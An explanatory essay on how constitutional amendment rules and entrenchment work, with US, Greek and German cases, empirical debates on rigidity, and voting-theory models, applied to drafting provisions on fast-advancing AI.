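# Amendment rules and entrenchment for constitutions facing rapid technological change

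## What are amendment rules, and why does fast-moving AI strain them?

A constitution is the supreme law of a country, so every ordinary law has to comply with it. It sets up the institutions of government, divides power among them and protects the rights of citizens. An amendment rule is the procedure a constitution sets for changing its own text. Over 96% of constitutions contain one, according to *Constitutional Amendment in Constitutional Democracies* (Albert, 2020).

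Constitutions need a special amendment procedure because they serve a different purpose from ordinary laws. A party that wins an election passes ordinary laws to carry out its programme, and the party that wins the next one can repeal them. The constitution sets the terms of that contest, such as who may vote, how long a government may sit and what it may not do to the people who voted against it. *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde, 2017), a guide for people who draft constitutions, quotes the German jurist Dieter Grimm, who argues that if politicians can rewrite the framework as easily as they act within it, the difference between constitution and ordinary law disappears. He wants constitutional change to involve different people and steps from ordinary lawmaking, as well as a larger majority.

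Entrenchment means making a provision harder to change than ordinary law. The most familiar way to do this is to require a supermajority, a share of votes above one half. The usual thresholds are three fifths and two thirds, though Böckenförde concedes that these numbers are somewhat arbitrary and that 65% or 70% would do as well. The threshold is meant to be high enough that a governing party cannot normally reach it alone and has to bargain with its opponents.

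An amendment's success also depends on whether the threshold is a share of votes cast or of all members. In Böckenförde's example, 60 members of a 100-seat parliament vote for an amendment, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. The amendment has three quarters of the votes cast, so it passes if the rule requires two thirds of votes cast. If the rule requires two thirds of all members, the amendment needs 67 votes and fails, because each abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

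Every threshold creates a blocking minority, the smallest group that can block an amendment. If a body has n members and an amendment needs k votes, that group has n − k + 1 members. In a parliament of 100, it takes 34 members to block a two-thirds vote of the full membership and only 21 to block a four-fifths vote. Raising the threshold therefore guards against the majority by letting a smaller group veto amendments.

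A constitution's rigidity is how hard it is to amend, either on paper or in practice, and the two can differ. Böckenförde expects a two-thirds rule to be much harder to meet in the Netherlands, where many parties share the seats, than in Saint Lucia, where voters elect a small parliament by plurality.

### The stages of an amendment under Article V

A typical amendment goes through four stages. Someone proposes a text, legislators and the public deliberate on it, a legislature or convention approves it, and ratification brings it into force. Article V of the US Constitution sets out its version in one long sentence.

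Either Congress or a national convention can propose an amendment to the US Constitution. Congress can do so "whenever two thirds of both houses shall deem it necessary" (Federal Register, *The Constitution of the United States*). It must call a convention if the legislatures of two thirds of the states apply for one. According to the National Archives' *Constitutional Amendment Process*, none of the 27 amendments came from a convention.

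Article V of the U.S. Constitution has no rule on deliberation, so Congress and the states decide how long to debate and whom to hear. Some other constitutions require the government to publish a draft amendment and invite comments before legislators vote.

Congress approves a proposed amendment by a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Article V*. The President has no role, so the resolution goes straight from Congress to the National Archives. The Archivist, who heads the agency, then sends it to the governor of each state.

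Ratification requires three quarters of the states, now 38 of 50. Congress decides whether state legislatures or special state conventions vote, and it has chosen conventions once, for the repeal of Prohibition in 1933. Where legislatures vote, each chamber votes on the exact text Congress adopted. NCSL's *Amending the U.S. Constitution* explains that a legislature that changes the wording invalidates its ratification. The amendment becomes part of the Constitution with the 38th ratification. After staff check that the documents are in order, the Archivist certifies the result but does not rule on whether a state's decision was valid in substance.

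These head counts give the blocking minority at each step, if everyone votes:

| Step | Needed | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the Senate | 67 of 100 senators | 34 senators |
| Approval in the House | 290 of 435 representatives | 146 representatives |
| Call for a convention | 34 of 50 states | 17 states |
| Ratification | 38 of 50 states | 13 states |

A group that holds 34 Senate seats can block every amendment proposed in Congress, but the states could still turn to a convention. Amendments proposed by either route must be ratified. Both chambers of a state legislature have to agree, so a majority in one chamber in each of 13 states can defeat an amendment that Congress sends to the legislatures.

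Most proposed amendments to the US Constitution never leave Congress. Members have introduced more than 10,000, of which Congress has sent 33 to the states and the states have ratified 27. The time from proposal to ratification varies widely. Congress sent the 27th Amendment to the states in 1789, and they finished ratifying it in 1992 (Kratz 2017). Since 1917, Congress has given the states seven years to act on nearly every amendment it has proposed.

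### Amendment, replacement and informal amendment

An amendment changes part of a constitution and leaves the rest standing. A replacement puts a new constitution in its place, and several countries have a more demanding procedure for it. Austria and Spain require a referendum for a total revision, while Bulgaria, Costa Rica and Nicaragua require voters to elect a constituent assembly. According to Böckenförde, the reasoning is that a power to amend a constitution does not include a power to replace it.

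The distinction is hard to maintain because a government can use the amendment procedure to change nearly everything. In 2017 Turkey amended its constitution to move from a parliamentary to a presidential system. The change cut the number of judges on the constitutional court and, according to Albert, gave the president almost unlimited powers. He calls this a "dismemberment", meaning a change that undoes one of a constitution's core commitments. He reserves "amendment" for changes that leave the constitution coherent with what it was before.

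Albert uses the label without judging a change's merit, and applies it even to the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. The label is a scholarly classification that does not appear in Article V, which prescribes the same steps for moving the date of a president's inauguration as for ending slavery. Someone who wants to remake the whole constitution may therefore be able to use a procedure that drafters intended for corrections.

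A constitution can also change through informal amendment, in which the text stays the same but courts reinterpret a provision or government institutions settle into a new practice. By Böckenförde's count, Americans had formally amended their Constitution on only 16 occasions in 224 years, but the Supreme Court frequently reinterpreted it over the same period. The Dutch parliament reduced the king's role in forming governments by changing its own standing orders. Böckenförde expects judges to reinterpret a constitution more when it is harder to amend formally. If he is right, a strict amendment rule leaves the courts to work out how an old provision applies to a new technology.

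### Too rigid or too loose

An amendment rule can fail by being too rigid or too loose. If it is too rigid, it keeps in place a provision that was mistaken from the start or has become outdated. If it is too loose, a temporary majority can remove a protection that other people, or the same people a few years later, turn out to need.

Even careful drafters make mistakes that become clear only when a constitution is used. Under the original US Constitution, each elector cast two votes for president, and the runner-up became vice president. In 1800 two candidates tied, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose Thomas Jefferson. The Twelfth Amendment then made electors vote separately for the two offices. Albert uses it as an example of a corrective amendment, which repairs a flaw in a constitution without otherwise changing its design. If the amendment rule had been much stricter,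 the flaw and the risk of another deadlock might have remained.

In 1861 the United States came close to entrenching a far worse mistake. To keep the slave states in the Union, two thirds of each house of Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress power to interfere with slavery in a state. Illinois, Ohio and Maryland ratified it, but the Civil War overtook it. Albert tells the story to show how odd the word "amendment" can be, since this proposal fitted the existing Constitution and the abolition of slavery did not. The story also bears on rigidity, because entrenchment protects whatever a large enough majority supports, and the majority in 1861 was willing to entrench slavery.

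A loose amendment rule is dangerous mainly because people already in office may use it to extend their term, weaken the opposition or limit civil and political rights. Böckenförde warns that such changes can undermine democracy. The next majority can often reverse the damage, but this remedy fails when the lost protection was a condition of fair elections. A government that has lengthened its own term or restricted who can vote may never have to face the voters who would undo the change.

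Any hurdle that stops bad amendments will also stop some good ones, so drafters have to decide whether it is worse to pass a bad amendment or to block a good one. Their answer depends on how quickly provisions go out of date and how hard it is to win back a lost protection, and advanced AI affects both.

### How AI raises the cost of both errors

One measure of the pace of AI is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, and a single one can take an expert weeks. Epoch AI once wrote that some of them might resist AI for decades. When the test came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last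 high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the organisation corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. A cleaner test may therefore explain part of the rise, but it cannot explain most of it. On the uncorrected problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13% with GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a later record of 38%. On the corrected problems, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 83.0% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for the new model.

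A mathematics test score gives an idea of how briefly a sensible assumption may last, although mathematical skill is far from political power and a drafter cannot use the score to predict which provisions will age badly. Someone who wrote a constitutional clause in July 2025 on the assumption that research mathematics was work for human experts would have had good evidence for it. Fourteen months later, that assumption was wrong. Congress usually allows seven years for ratification alone, which is six times as long. States can act faster, and sometimes do, but an amendment that takes close to the full period could be ratified after several generations of AI systems have come and gone.

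The worry about abuse is that a ruler who controlled AI systems able to replace soldiers, officials and workers could stay in power without their cooperation. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators rely on others, since armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. Wiblin's (2025) interview with the researcher Tom Davidson covers the same argument for workers, whom AI might replace in economic production.

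People who lost a legal protection have sometimes won it back because soldiers refused to fire or workers refused to work. If AI makes such refusals ineffective, it will remove the last remedy for an amendment rule that is too loose, and a protection that a temporary majority repeals could be gone for good. This forecast may prove wrong, and nobody has yet used such systems to govern a country.

Both pressures can fall on the same provision. Suppose a constitution requires a human officer to approve every use of force by an autonomous weapon. Fear of abuse is a reason to make that clause too hard for any one government to amend. Yet within a few years such weapons might act so fast, and in such numbers, that the officer's approval becomes a formality. If the clause is almost impossible to amend, it will stay in the text even though it no longer protects anyone.

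## How fast do constitutions change, and how much does the amendment rule decide?

Greece is partway through adding AI to its constitution, and its timetable gives an idea of how long a country needs to add such a clause and how long it must then wait to change it. In May 2026 Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis presented dozens of constitutional changes to lawmakers from his centre-right party, New Democracy. One of them, a new Article 5B, would require AI to serve individual freedom and the well-being of society, in a way that reduces its risks and uses its benefits. The wording is very general, but Evripidis Stylianidis, the government's lead lawmaker on the revision, expects the changes to act as a long-term guardrail, according to The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI*.

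### From proposal to correction in Greece

Article 110 of the Greek constitution spreads a revision over two parliaments, with an election between them. At least 50 of the 300 members of Parliament must propose the revision. Parliament then votes twice, at least a month apart, to decide which provisions need revising. The next Parliament decides on the revision itself during its opening session. The Comparative Constitutions Project provides an English text in *Greece's Constitution of 1975 with Amendments through 2019*.

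One of the two parliaments must approve the change by a three-fifths majority of all its members, which is 180 votes, and the other by an absolute majority, which is 151. If the outgoing Parliament approves it with at least 180 votes, its successor needs only 151. If the outgoing Parliament approves it with 151 to 179 votes, its successor needs 180.

On 27 July 2026, 161 members voted for the AI clause, 94 voted against and 39 answered "present". On 16 September the count was 161 for, 95 against and 37 present, according to Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). Neither the clause nor any of the government's other proposals reached 180 votes in July, as Ta Nea's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reported, or in September. They therefore all go to the next Parliament, where each needs 180 votes.

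In the next Parliament, 121 members will be enough to block the clause. Its supporters are now 19 votes short of the 180 they will need, but the 37 members who answered "present" in September could close that gap. If they had all voted yes, the clause would have had 198 votes. Skai.gr says they were declining to take a position for now, and expects the provisions with many "present" votes to have the best chance of a deal. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the election will redistribute the seats.

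The date of adoption depends on when the election is held. Carassava's *Mitsotakis Rules Out Snap Election, Eyes Spring 2027 Vote* (2026) reports that Mitsotakis ruled out an early election in June and planned to hold it in spring 2027, before Greece takes over the presidency of the EU Council on 1 July. On 1 December 2026 the government spokesman repeated that Greeks would vote in 2027, from May onwards. Ethnos' *Οι επικρατέστερες ημερομηνίες για κάλπες, τα εκλογικά σενάρια που κλείνει η κυβέρνηση* (2026) calls an earlier election the least likely scenario but does not exclude it.

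If Greece holds its election in May 2027, the new Parliament could adopt Article 5B in about June, some 13 months after Mitsotakis presented it, but it will probably take longer. At the last revision, the election was on 7 July 2019 and the new Parliament adopted the changes on 25 November. The same interval after a May election would end in October 2027.

Correcting the clause would take far longer than adopting it, because Article 110 forbids a new revision until five years after the last one. If Parliament adopts the clause in June 2027, it could correct it in June 2032 at the earliest, and only if it may hold the two preparatory ballots during those five years. If the ban also covers the ballots, the procedure cannot begin until June 2032, and an election must follow before Parliament can adopt the correction. Greek parliaments sit for up to four years, so regular elections would fall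 in 2027, 2031 and 2035. Unless a government called an early election, the Parliament elected in 2035 would be the first that could correct the clause.

The five-year wait applies to the whole constitution. Suppose the next Parliament adopts postal voting, another of the 33 proposals that Μανούρα (2026) covers in *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*, but rejects the AI clause. Greece could not then add any AI clause before mid-2032. Parliament could still pass ordinary laws on AI, and courts could reinterpret existing articles, but neither would entrench a protection. The Greek wait is more than four times as long as AI systems took to master Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems.

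### Eight days, a hundred days and two centuries

Other countries have amended their constitutions much faster than Greece can, and also much more slowly. These are the dates of four cases:

| Amendment | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, borrowing rules | First reading, 13 March 2025 | Upper house approves, 21 March 2025 | 8 days |
| US, 26th Amendment | Congress proposes, 23 March 1971 | States ratify, 1 July 1971 | 100 days |
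| Greece, Article 5B | First ballot, 27 July 2026 | Next Parliament adopts, about June 2027 at the earliest | About 11 months |
| US, 27th Amendment | Congress proposes, 25 September 1789 | States ratify, May 1992 | About 202 years |

The American figures cover ratification alone, while the German one covers the votes in both houses, so the table is only a rough comparison.

Germany's 2025 amendment loosened the "debt brake", a constitutional limit on government borrowing, mainly to pay for defence and infrastructure. Amendments need the support of two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Germans had elected a new Bundestag on 23 February, but the old one kept its powers until the new one met on 25 March. In the new Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left Party would together hold 216 of 630 seats,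 five more than needed to block an amendment. The parties that wanted the change therefore passed it in the old Bundestag on 18 March, with 512 votes when 489 were required.

The two-thirds rule did not slow the outgoing members down, because they already had the votes. It gave them a reason to hurry, since they were about to lose that majority. The Greek rule would have prevented this, because a parliament that voters have already replaced cannot complete a revision there. Opinions differ on whether the outgoing members should have been able to amend the constitution. They had a valid mandate and faced an urgent question about defence, but voters had just chosen a parliament in which the same proposal might have failed.

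The 26th and 27th Amendments to the US Constitution went through the same Article V procedure. The 26th lowered the voting age to 18. The Supreme Court had ruled in December 1970 that Congress could set the voting age for federal elections but not for state ones, so states had a practical reason to ratify quickly, to avoid the cost of keeping two lists of voters. The 27th delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. Few states took an interest at first, but Congress had set no deadline, so the proposal stayed open until a campaign revived it in the 1980s.

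Ratification took more than 700 times as long in one case as in the other, so the rule cannot explain the difference. Albert's essay *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* makes a similar point about whole periods. It counts 15 amendments in the first third of the US Constitution's life, seven in the second and five in the third. In the 1910s Americans adopted four amendments in less than a decade, and some observers worried that the Constitution had become as easy to change as a statute. Members of Congress even proposed making Article V stricter. Albert considers the Constitution practically unamendable now, though the required majorities are the same as they were in the 1910s.

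The same fraction can also become harder to reach as a country grows. Three quarters of the states meant 10 of 13 in 1789 and means 38 of 50 today. The legal scholar Rosalind Dixon, whom Albert cites, estimates that a threshold of 62%, or 31 states, would now be as demanding as the original one was.

A simple calculation supports her for some proposals but not others. If each state independently has a 70% chance of ratifying, the chance of reaching three-quarters is about 42% with 13 states (at least 10 must ratify) but only about 22% with 50 (at least 38). If each state has an 80% chance, the chance of reaching three-quarters rises from about 75% with 13 states to about 81% with 50. With more states, the share that ratifies tends to be closer to the average level of support, so ratification becomes less likely if that level is below three-quarters and more likely if it is above. Real states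 do not decide independently, because national parties coordinate them, and Albert regards party division as a major reason for today's deadlock.

### Rankings that disagree

Political scientists have tried to measure how much the written rule matters by scoring constitutions for rigidity and comparing the scores with how often each country amends. The scoring has proved difficult. Donald Lutz ranked 32 national constitutions, with the United States' at the hard end and New Zealand's at the easy end, since a simple majority in New Zealand's single chamber can change it. Astrid Lorenz ranked 39 and found Belgium's the most rigid, ahead of those of the United States and Bolivia. Arend Lijphart grouped countries by the majority they require for an amendment, and his most rigid group includes Japan, Germany and the United States.

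Japan has never amended its constitution since it took effect in 1947. Germany has amended its own more than 60 times since 1949, including in 2025, when the process took about a week. A measure that treats the two as equally rigid may describe their written thresholds correctly, but it gives a drafter almost no help in predicting how often or how quickly a constitution with those thresholds will change.

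The indexes also agree poorly with one another. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), compared several of them and found only three pairs with a correlation above 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two indexes rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. One pair had a negative correlation, meaning that constitutions that scored high on one index tended to score low on the other.

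Amendment difficulty is hard to measure partly because drafters can make amendment harder in several ways and often use one in place of another. For example, countries with two legislative chambers tend to require a smaller supermajority in each chamber than single-chamber countries do in theirs. An index based only on the size of the required majority will therefore underestimate how hard amendment is in two-chamber countries, and one based only on the number of bodies that must agree will underestimate it in single-chamber countries.

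### The case for amendment culture

Ginsburg and Melton proposed a different explanation, "amendment culture", which is a country's shared attitude to whether amending the constitution is desirable, whatever the proposal. Nobody has surveyed this attitude worldwide and back through history, so they estimated it from how often a country had amended its previous constitution. On this measure the United States has the most restrictive culture possible, because Americans never amended the Articles of Confederation before replacing them in 1789.

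The data cover 790 current and past constitutions. A regression estimated how much each of several factors contributed to how often a country amended its constitution, holding the other factors constant. The factors included the size of the required majority, the number of bodies that could propose or had to approve an amendment, and whether the legislature had to vote in more than one session. They also included the constitution's length and age, and the amendment rate under the previous constitution.

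*Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* concludes that a country's culture predicts how often it amends its constitution better than its amendment rule does. The past amendment rate predicted the present one, but none of the procedural rules had a statistically significant effect, meaning one too large to put down to chance. Several had the opposite sign from the one expected, with larger required majorities associated with more amendments. Only the number of approving bodies had the expected sign.

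Albert is sceptical for other reasons. Drawing on the history of individual countries, he doubts that anyone can score the difficulty of amendment from a constitution's text, because so much of that difficulty comes from outside it. Politicians add unwritten steps to the procedure, citizens come to revere the document, and parties move further apart in their views. He describes three kinds of amendment culture, which speed up formal amendment, redirect change to other channels or stop it altogether. Canada is his example of a country where change has stopped, since decades of damaging failures left politicians unwilling to try again. In the United States, change has moved to courts, ordinary statutes and presidential practice. He calls studies of amendment difficulty "doomed to failure", as quoted in Tsebelis's *Changing the Rules* (2025).

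*The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* argues that legally questionable amendments have been the norm in US history, and that their success has not depended mainly on following the written procedure.

### The case for the written rule

George Tsebelis, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has made the most detailed case that the text of the amendment rule matters. His theory is about veto players, the people or bodies who must agree to a change. For example, the 100 members of a parliament could be lined up from the one who wants the loosest control of AI to the one who wants the tightest. The constitution's existing provision on AI falls somewhere along that line.

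When a chamber's 100 members are ordered by the position they prefer, and an amendment needs 51 votes, a provision is safe only if it lies between the 50th and 51st members. Anywhere else, at least 51 members want to move it in the same direction. If an amendment needs 67 votes, the safe range runs from the 34th member to the 67th, since neither side has 67 votes. With a threshold of 80, it runs from the 21st member to the 80th. Political scientists call this range the core. A second chamber with a veto can widen it, because a provision then survives if either chamber lacks the votes to move it.

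A strict rule therefore makes amendments rare, because most provisions will fall inside a wide core. A loose rule allows amendments, but members will still leave a provision alone if they are content with it or disagree about which way to move it. Tsebelis concludes that researchers should expect rigid constitutions to cluster at low rates of amendment and flexible ones to spread out, with some changing often and others hardly at all. They should not expect a straight line between rigidity and amendment.

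To test this, he scored constitutions from their text, based on how many bodies must approve an amendment, the majority required in each, and any delays, intervening elections and alternative routes. An earlier version of the index, in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis 2021), covered 94 democracies, and the 2025 book covers 103. For each country, he calculated the share of its democratic years in which it amended its constitution, and he asked country experts to classify the amendments as insignificant, significant or fundamental.

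As he had predicted, countries with more rigid constitutions amended them less on average and differed less from one another in how often they did so. The pattern was stronger once he set aside trivial amendments. His model improved on one that ignored rigidity, with a p-value of 0.001 for all amendments and 0.00005 for the significant and fundamental ones together. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if rigidity had no effect. The expert ratings are a weak point, since some countries had only one respondent and none had more than six.

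In reply to Ginsburg and Melton, Tsebelis sees no good reason why politicians deciding on an amendment today should be guided by how often their predecessors amended a different document. He also found that most democracies in his sample that had replaced their constitution kept much the same amendment rule. The past amendment rate may therefore reflect a rule that is still largely in force, and Ginsburg and Melton may have attributed the rule's effect to culture.

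His statistical objection is that including the past amendment rate in a regression can hide the effects of everything that shaped that rate. He demonstrated this with artificial data, in which he gave three procedural rules positive effects on the amendment rate and gave the past rate an effect of 0.8. A regression like Ginsburg and Melton's on 100 of these invented cases found no significant effect for any of the rules, gave two of them the wrong sign, and overstated the effect of the past rate at 0.98. This proves that their result could have arisen even if rules matter, but not that it did arise that way.

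He replies to Albert that unwritten influences make amendment easier in some countries and harder in others, so they cancel out over a large enough group. To illustrate this, he ran another simulation in which the unwritten part of rigidity varied much more than the written part and rigidity had a true effect of −0.6 on the amendment rate. The estimate was −1.55 with 10 invented countries and −0.62 with 100.

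The same simulation also gives Albert some support. With 100 countries, the written rules explained under 6% of the differences in amendment rates. A researcher could thus measure a rule's average effect quite accurately and still be unable to predict its effect in the one country a drafter is writing for. The cancelling out also depends on the unwritten influences being unrelated to the rule. If strict rules lead politicians to find ways around them, as Albert believes has happened in the United States, the influences tend to work in one direction and do not cancel out.

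The two sides also study different groups of countries. Ginsburg and Melton include constitutions from every kind of regime. Tsebelis excludes non-democracies because their rulers often ignore the constitution, and its text cannot explain much when they do. His results are therefore the better guide for a country whose officials obey the constitution, and they suggest that strict rules do hold back important amendments there. They provide no evidence about a government that can disregard the rules, which is the danger that a concentration of AI power would bring.

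The evidence also suggests that drafters can slow constitutional change more reliably than they can speed it up. A high threshold lets a blocking minority keep a protection in place for as long as it wants, but a legislature may leave an outdated clause unchanged even when the threshold for amending it is low. Drafters who want a provision on AI reconsidered every few years will therefore need more than an easy amendment rule.

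### How long constitutions last

Entrenchment protects a clause only while its constitution survives, and most constitutions do not last long. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009), a study of national constitutions since 1789, is the source of the standard figure of 19 years. Writers often quote this as the median lifespan, but Albert, interviewed in The Sun Magazine's *Made to Be Broken*, calls it a global average that includes constitutions that lasted a year or even a month. He gives an average of 43 years for democracies.

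If a constitution were equally likely to end in any year, a mean lifespan of 19 years would imply that about 23% end within five years, the length of the Greek wait. A mean of 43 years would imply about 11%. If 19 years is the median instead, the figure is about 17%. In practice the risk varies from year to year, and many constitutions fail soon after adoption, so an old and settled one should do better than these figures suggest. But in an unstable country, replacement is a serious threat to any clause in a new constitution, however well its drafters entrenched it.

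Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer. They argue that a country under pressure to change its institutions will amend its constitution if it can and replace it if it cannot. The evidence is less favourable for very flexible constitutions. Lutz found that constitutions amended at a moderate rate lasted longest, and that those amended very rarely or very often were more likely to be replaced.

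This does not mean that flexibility by itself keeps a constitution alive. A country with calm politics may amend its constitution occasionally and see no need to replace it, while a country in turmoil may amend heavily shortly before adopting a new one. The dispute over culture also shows that how often a country amends its constitution is not the same as how difficult its rule makes amendment. Japan's constitution has lasted since 1947 without a single amendment, and the US Constitution has outlived nearly all others despite having one of the strictest amendment procedures in the world.

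Countries replace their constitutions often enough that drafters should take replacement into account when they set an amendment threshold. Between 1978 and 2009, every Latin American country except Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay adopted a new constitution, and some did so more than once. When a country replaces its constitution, even a clause that required nine tenths of the legislature to amend survives only if the new text includes it.

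## How hard to amend should a constitution be when the future is uncertain?

Since the 1960s, economists have tried to work out how large a majority a group should require to change its rules when its members do not yet know what they will want. Their answers range from a bare majority to unanimity, depending on their assumptions. The models leave out most of politics, but they help drafters see which facts would justify a high threshold and which would justify a low one.

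### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built the first influential model in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In its central chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (online at Econlib), a person choosing a voting rule weighs two costs. External costs are the losses she expects from decisions others make against her wishes. They fall as the required majority rises, reaching zero under unanimity because she can then veto anything that hurts her. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to get enough people to agree, and they rise with the required majority. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

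These invented numbers show how the sum behaves:

| Threshold | External costs | Decision costs | Sum | Sum if decision costs halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 40 | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| Two thirds | 20 | 18 | 38 | 29 |
| Three quarters | 14 | 26 | 40 | 27 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

In the model, a two-thirds threshold is best at first, and three quarters is best once agreement becomes easier to reach. Buchanan and Tullock argue in Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity* that everyone should want unanimity if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort. In Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they call decision costs, meaning the time and effort needed to reach agreement, the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity. The best threshold in the model would therefore rise if AI systems made it much easier to find a text that many parties could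 accept. Easier negotiation would not help, however, with a member who refuses every offer because he gains from the existing text.

The model gives a single best threshold only if the two cost curves have the right shape. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen 2024) also shows cases with concave costs and with several optimal majorities. If both curves are concave, their sum is lowest at one end of the scale, so the best rule is either unanimity or letting any one person decide. Drafters cannot observe either curve, so they cannot derive a threshold from the model.

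External costs are also an incomplete measure because they include what a person loses when others impose a change on her, but not what she loses when others block a change she needs.

### Equal stakes favour a simple majority

In 1969, Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor treated blocking a change a person wants and passing one the person opposes as equal losses. They judged voting rules by responsiveness, the probability that the group's decision matches what a person turns out to want. If everyone's wishes count equally, simple majority gives the highest average responsiveness. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) states the general version of the theorem, in which some people's wishes may count for more and the best rule gives their votes more weight.

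If five voters are each equally likely to favour or oppose a future proposal, independently of the others, and it needs three votes to pass, each voter has about a 69% chance of getting the outcome she wants. The chance falls to 62.5% if the proposal needs four votes and to 53% if it needs all five. The three-vote rule satisfies the most people because the larger group always gets its way.

Surprisingly, Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, find that voters prefer simple majority to a higher threshold even in a very conservative society, where each has only a 1% chance of favouring a change. They will vote down most changes anyway, and on the rare occasion when a majority favours one, each voter is more likely to belong to that majority than to the minority.

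The theorem assumes that a person who suffers an unwanted change loses as much as a person who is denied a wanted one. Suppose instead that each supporter of an amendment gains 1 if it passes and each opponent loses r. The amendment then does more good than harm only if its supporters' share of the vote exceeds r/(1 + r). This threshold is one half when r is 1, two thirds when r is 2 and three quarters when r is 3. A supermajority requirement therefore makes sense for rights whose repeal would hurt some people far more than it would help others.

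Strength of feeling also matters in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012), which models a committee that keeps voting, at a cost, until one side reaches the threshold. Simple majority rule is inefficient in this model because it ignores how strongly members feel. A supermajority rule shifts power from the median voter to more extreme voters.

Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, model the choice of an amendment threshold. Before they know their own preferences, voters choose a policy and the share of votes needed to change it later. A low threshold risks "oppression", in which a majority gains a little from a change that hurts others badly, while a high one risks "blocking", in which a few people stop a change that would help many. The best threshold rises with the importance of the issue and the spread of opinion, and if the worst outcome is bad enough,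 every voter wants a veto.

The best threshold also falls as the number of voters grows, because each person is then less likely to end up in an oppressed minority. On this basis, Dixon estimates that requiring 62% of the states now would be as demanding as requiring three quarters was in 1789. The same calculation gives 59% for the Senate and 53% for the House. It assumes that Article V was optimal when Americans adopted it.

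The model seems to support a veto over changes to the most important clauses, such as one against AI-enabled seizures of power, but only if the status quo is tolerable. In Dixon and Holden's worked example, the existing policy lies in the middle of the scale, so nobody can be further from it than half the scale's length, and a veto protects everyone from something worse. If a new technology turned the existing text into one of the worst outcomes, a veto would trap people in it.

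### Amendments that go round in circles

A low threshold can also let a constitution change repeatedly without settling. Suppose a parliament has three equal groups that disagree about a clause on AI. The first prefers a ban to licensing and licensing to no rule. The second prefers licensing to no rule and no rule to a ban. The third prefers no rule to a ban and a ban to licensing. Two thirds of the members would support replacing licensing with a ban, then the ban with no rule, then no rule with licensing again.

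With four groups and four options, the same pattern produces a cycle under a three-quarters rule, and larger examples can produce cycles under any threshold short of unanimity. But Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) found in *On 64%-Majority Rule* that a 64% threshold prevents all such cycles if people's attitudes are similar enough.

Each voter can be represented as a point on a map, with one direction showing how tightly she wants to control AI and the other how much she wants to spend on it. She prefers whichever proposal is closer to her point. Roughly speaking, the points have to form a single mass that thins out smoothly from its centre.

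Suppose the existing clause sits at the average of all voters' preferred positions on two issues. The voters who prefer a given rival proposal all lie on the rival's side of a straight line that runs between the rival and the average. If voters are spread evenly over a region with no dents or gaps, at most five ninths of them, or about 56%, can lie on that side. With more issues the maximum rises, but it never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, so a 64% threshold is just high enough to protect the average position.

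This gives drafters an argument other than custom for a threshold near two thirds. It does not apply to the three groups in the parliament above, because their preferences do not form a single cluster. A country whose parties have split into hostile camps cannot rely on the result either, even though it may have the most to fear from repeated reversals.

### Would the rule survive a vote on itself?

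A supermajority threshold also offers little protection if a simple majority can lower it. School bonds in California needed the approval of two thirds of voters until 2000, when Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55%. The proposition itself needed only a simple majority, and it passed with 53.4% of the vote.

Barbera and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative rule could win enough votes, under the current one, to replace it. In their model, each voter knows how likely she is to favour future changes and wants the threshold that gives her the best chance of getting her way. In one example with five voters, three each have a 50% chance of favouring a change and want a threshold of two votes. The fourth has a 37.5% chance and wants three, and the fifth has an 18.75% chance and wants four.

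| Votes now required | Who would change the rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five voters | Threshold rises |
| 2 | Voters 4 and 5 | Threshold rises to 3 |
| 3 | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Threshold falls to 2 |
| 4 | Voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Threshold falls to 3 |
| 5 | All five voters | Threshold falls |

No threshold is stable, and the group switches back and forth between requiring two votes and requiring three. This happens because two voters out of five can decide. If the group rules out thresholds below a majority, at least one self-stable rule always exists.

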